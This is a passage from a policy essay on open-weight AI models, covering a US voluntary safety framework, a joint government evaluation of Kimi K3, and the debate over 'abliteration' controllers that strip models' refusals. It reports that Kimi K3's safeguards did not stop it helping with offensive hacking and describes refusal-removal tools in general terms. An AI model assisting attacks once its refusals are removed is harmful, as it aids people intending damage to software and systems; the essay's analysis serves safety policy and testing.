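The United States relies more on cooperation. In August 2026, the Trump administration introduced a voluntary framework for safety checks before major developers release new models. 商傳媒 reports that the framework doesn't cover open-source models and that no federal policy requires developers to build in particular safeguards. At a White House summit in late September, technology leaders signed a document agreeing that AI companies should "self-police". President Trump reportedly called the document "morally binding". *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* (Wright, 2026) describes the event as a display of unity behind American dominance in AI.

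Government researchers do examine open-weight models outside that framework. The American and British AI testing institutes jointly evaluated Kimi K3. The model was well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, but its safeguards didn't stop it from helping with such work, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Testing a model before release can't cover every later change to it, but testers can attach a controller themselves and measure what the model does when its refusals fail. For an open-weight model, this result is more useful than the refusal rate because the developer can't keep the refusals in place. Based on the result, the developer could remove some capabilities or delay the release. A law that required testing would address the risk from controllers only if it required this kind of test.

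### The case for and against restriction

Restricting all controllers would take away useful tools. Hegazy and colleagues' controller roughly tripled how often one model refused toxic prompts, and honesty steering helped an automated auditor find hidden behaviours about twice as often. Outside researchers also need open weights to study a model's activations. *Deep Ignorance* takes the dangers of open models seriously, but still credits them with greater transparency, more research and less concentration of power.

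A ban would also be hard to write because the same equations can strengthen or weaken refusals. The law would have to define a harmful controller by its purpose or effects. Anyone who only wants a model to stop refusing can already download one of thousands of altered models.

Defenders of altered models go further and deny that removing refusals is harmful in itself. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it simply turns a model into "an answering machine". He regards the safety training it removes as censorship. Wright argues that the alarm over such models owes as much to competition within the American AI industry as to safety, if not more. Companies that sell closed models do stand to gain from limits on free rivals, but their motives don't affect whether a particular model can write a working exploit.

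People who want limits worry mainly about scale. George Kurtz, chief executive of the security company CrowdStrike, warned in November that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails". He has a commercial interest in saying this, but Alan Woodward, the University of Surrey expert, also called Hugging Face a "natural magnet for the bad guys" and said its role needs discussion. The investor Ejaaz Amahadeen, quoted by 商傳媒, fears a grey market in which companies buy models without safeguards. Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn".

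A platform that distributes a model to everyone will reach some people who intend harm. Weidmann is right that removing refusals doesn't reveal what a person intends, but that doesn't answer this concern about scale. The case for limits is strongest for highly capable models and for products that sellers advertise for attacks. It is much weaker for controllers in general, which have clear safety uses and little demonstrated misuse.

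Moonshot takes a middle position, arguing that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review, but that dangerous capabilities should spread gradually. Releasing open models a few months after comparable closed ones could give those teams time to find and fix flaws before attackers get the same tools for free. The delay helps only if defenders can fix the weakness in time. Software companies can issue an update within days, but a new vaccine takes far longer, so a delay that helps against hacking may do little against biological weapons.
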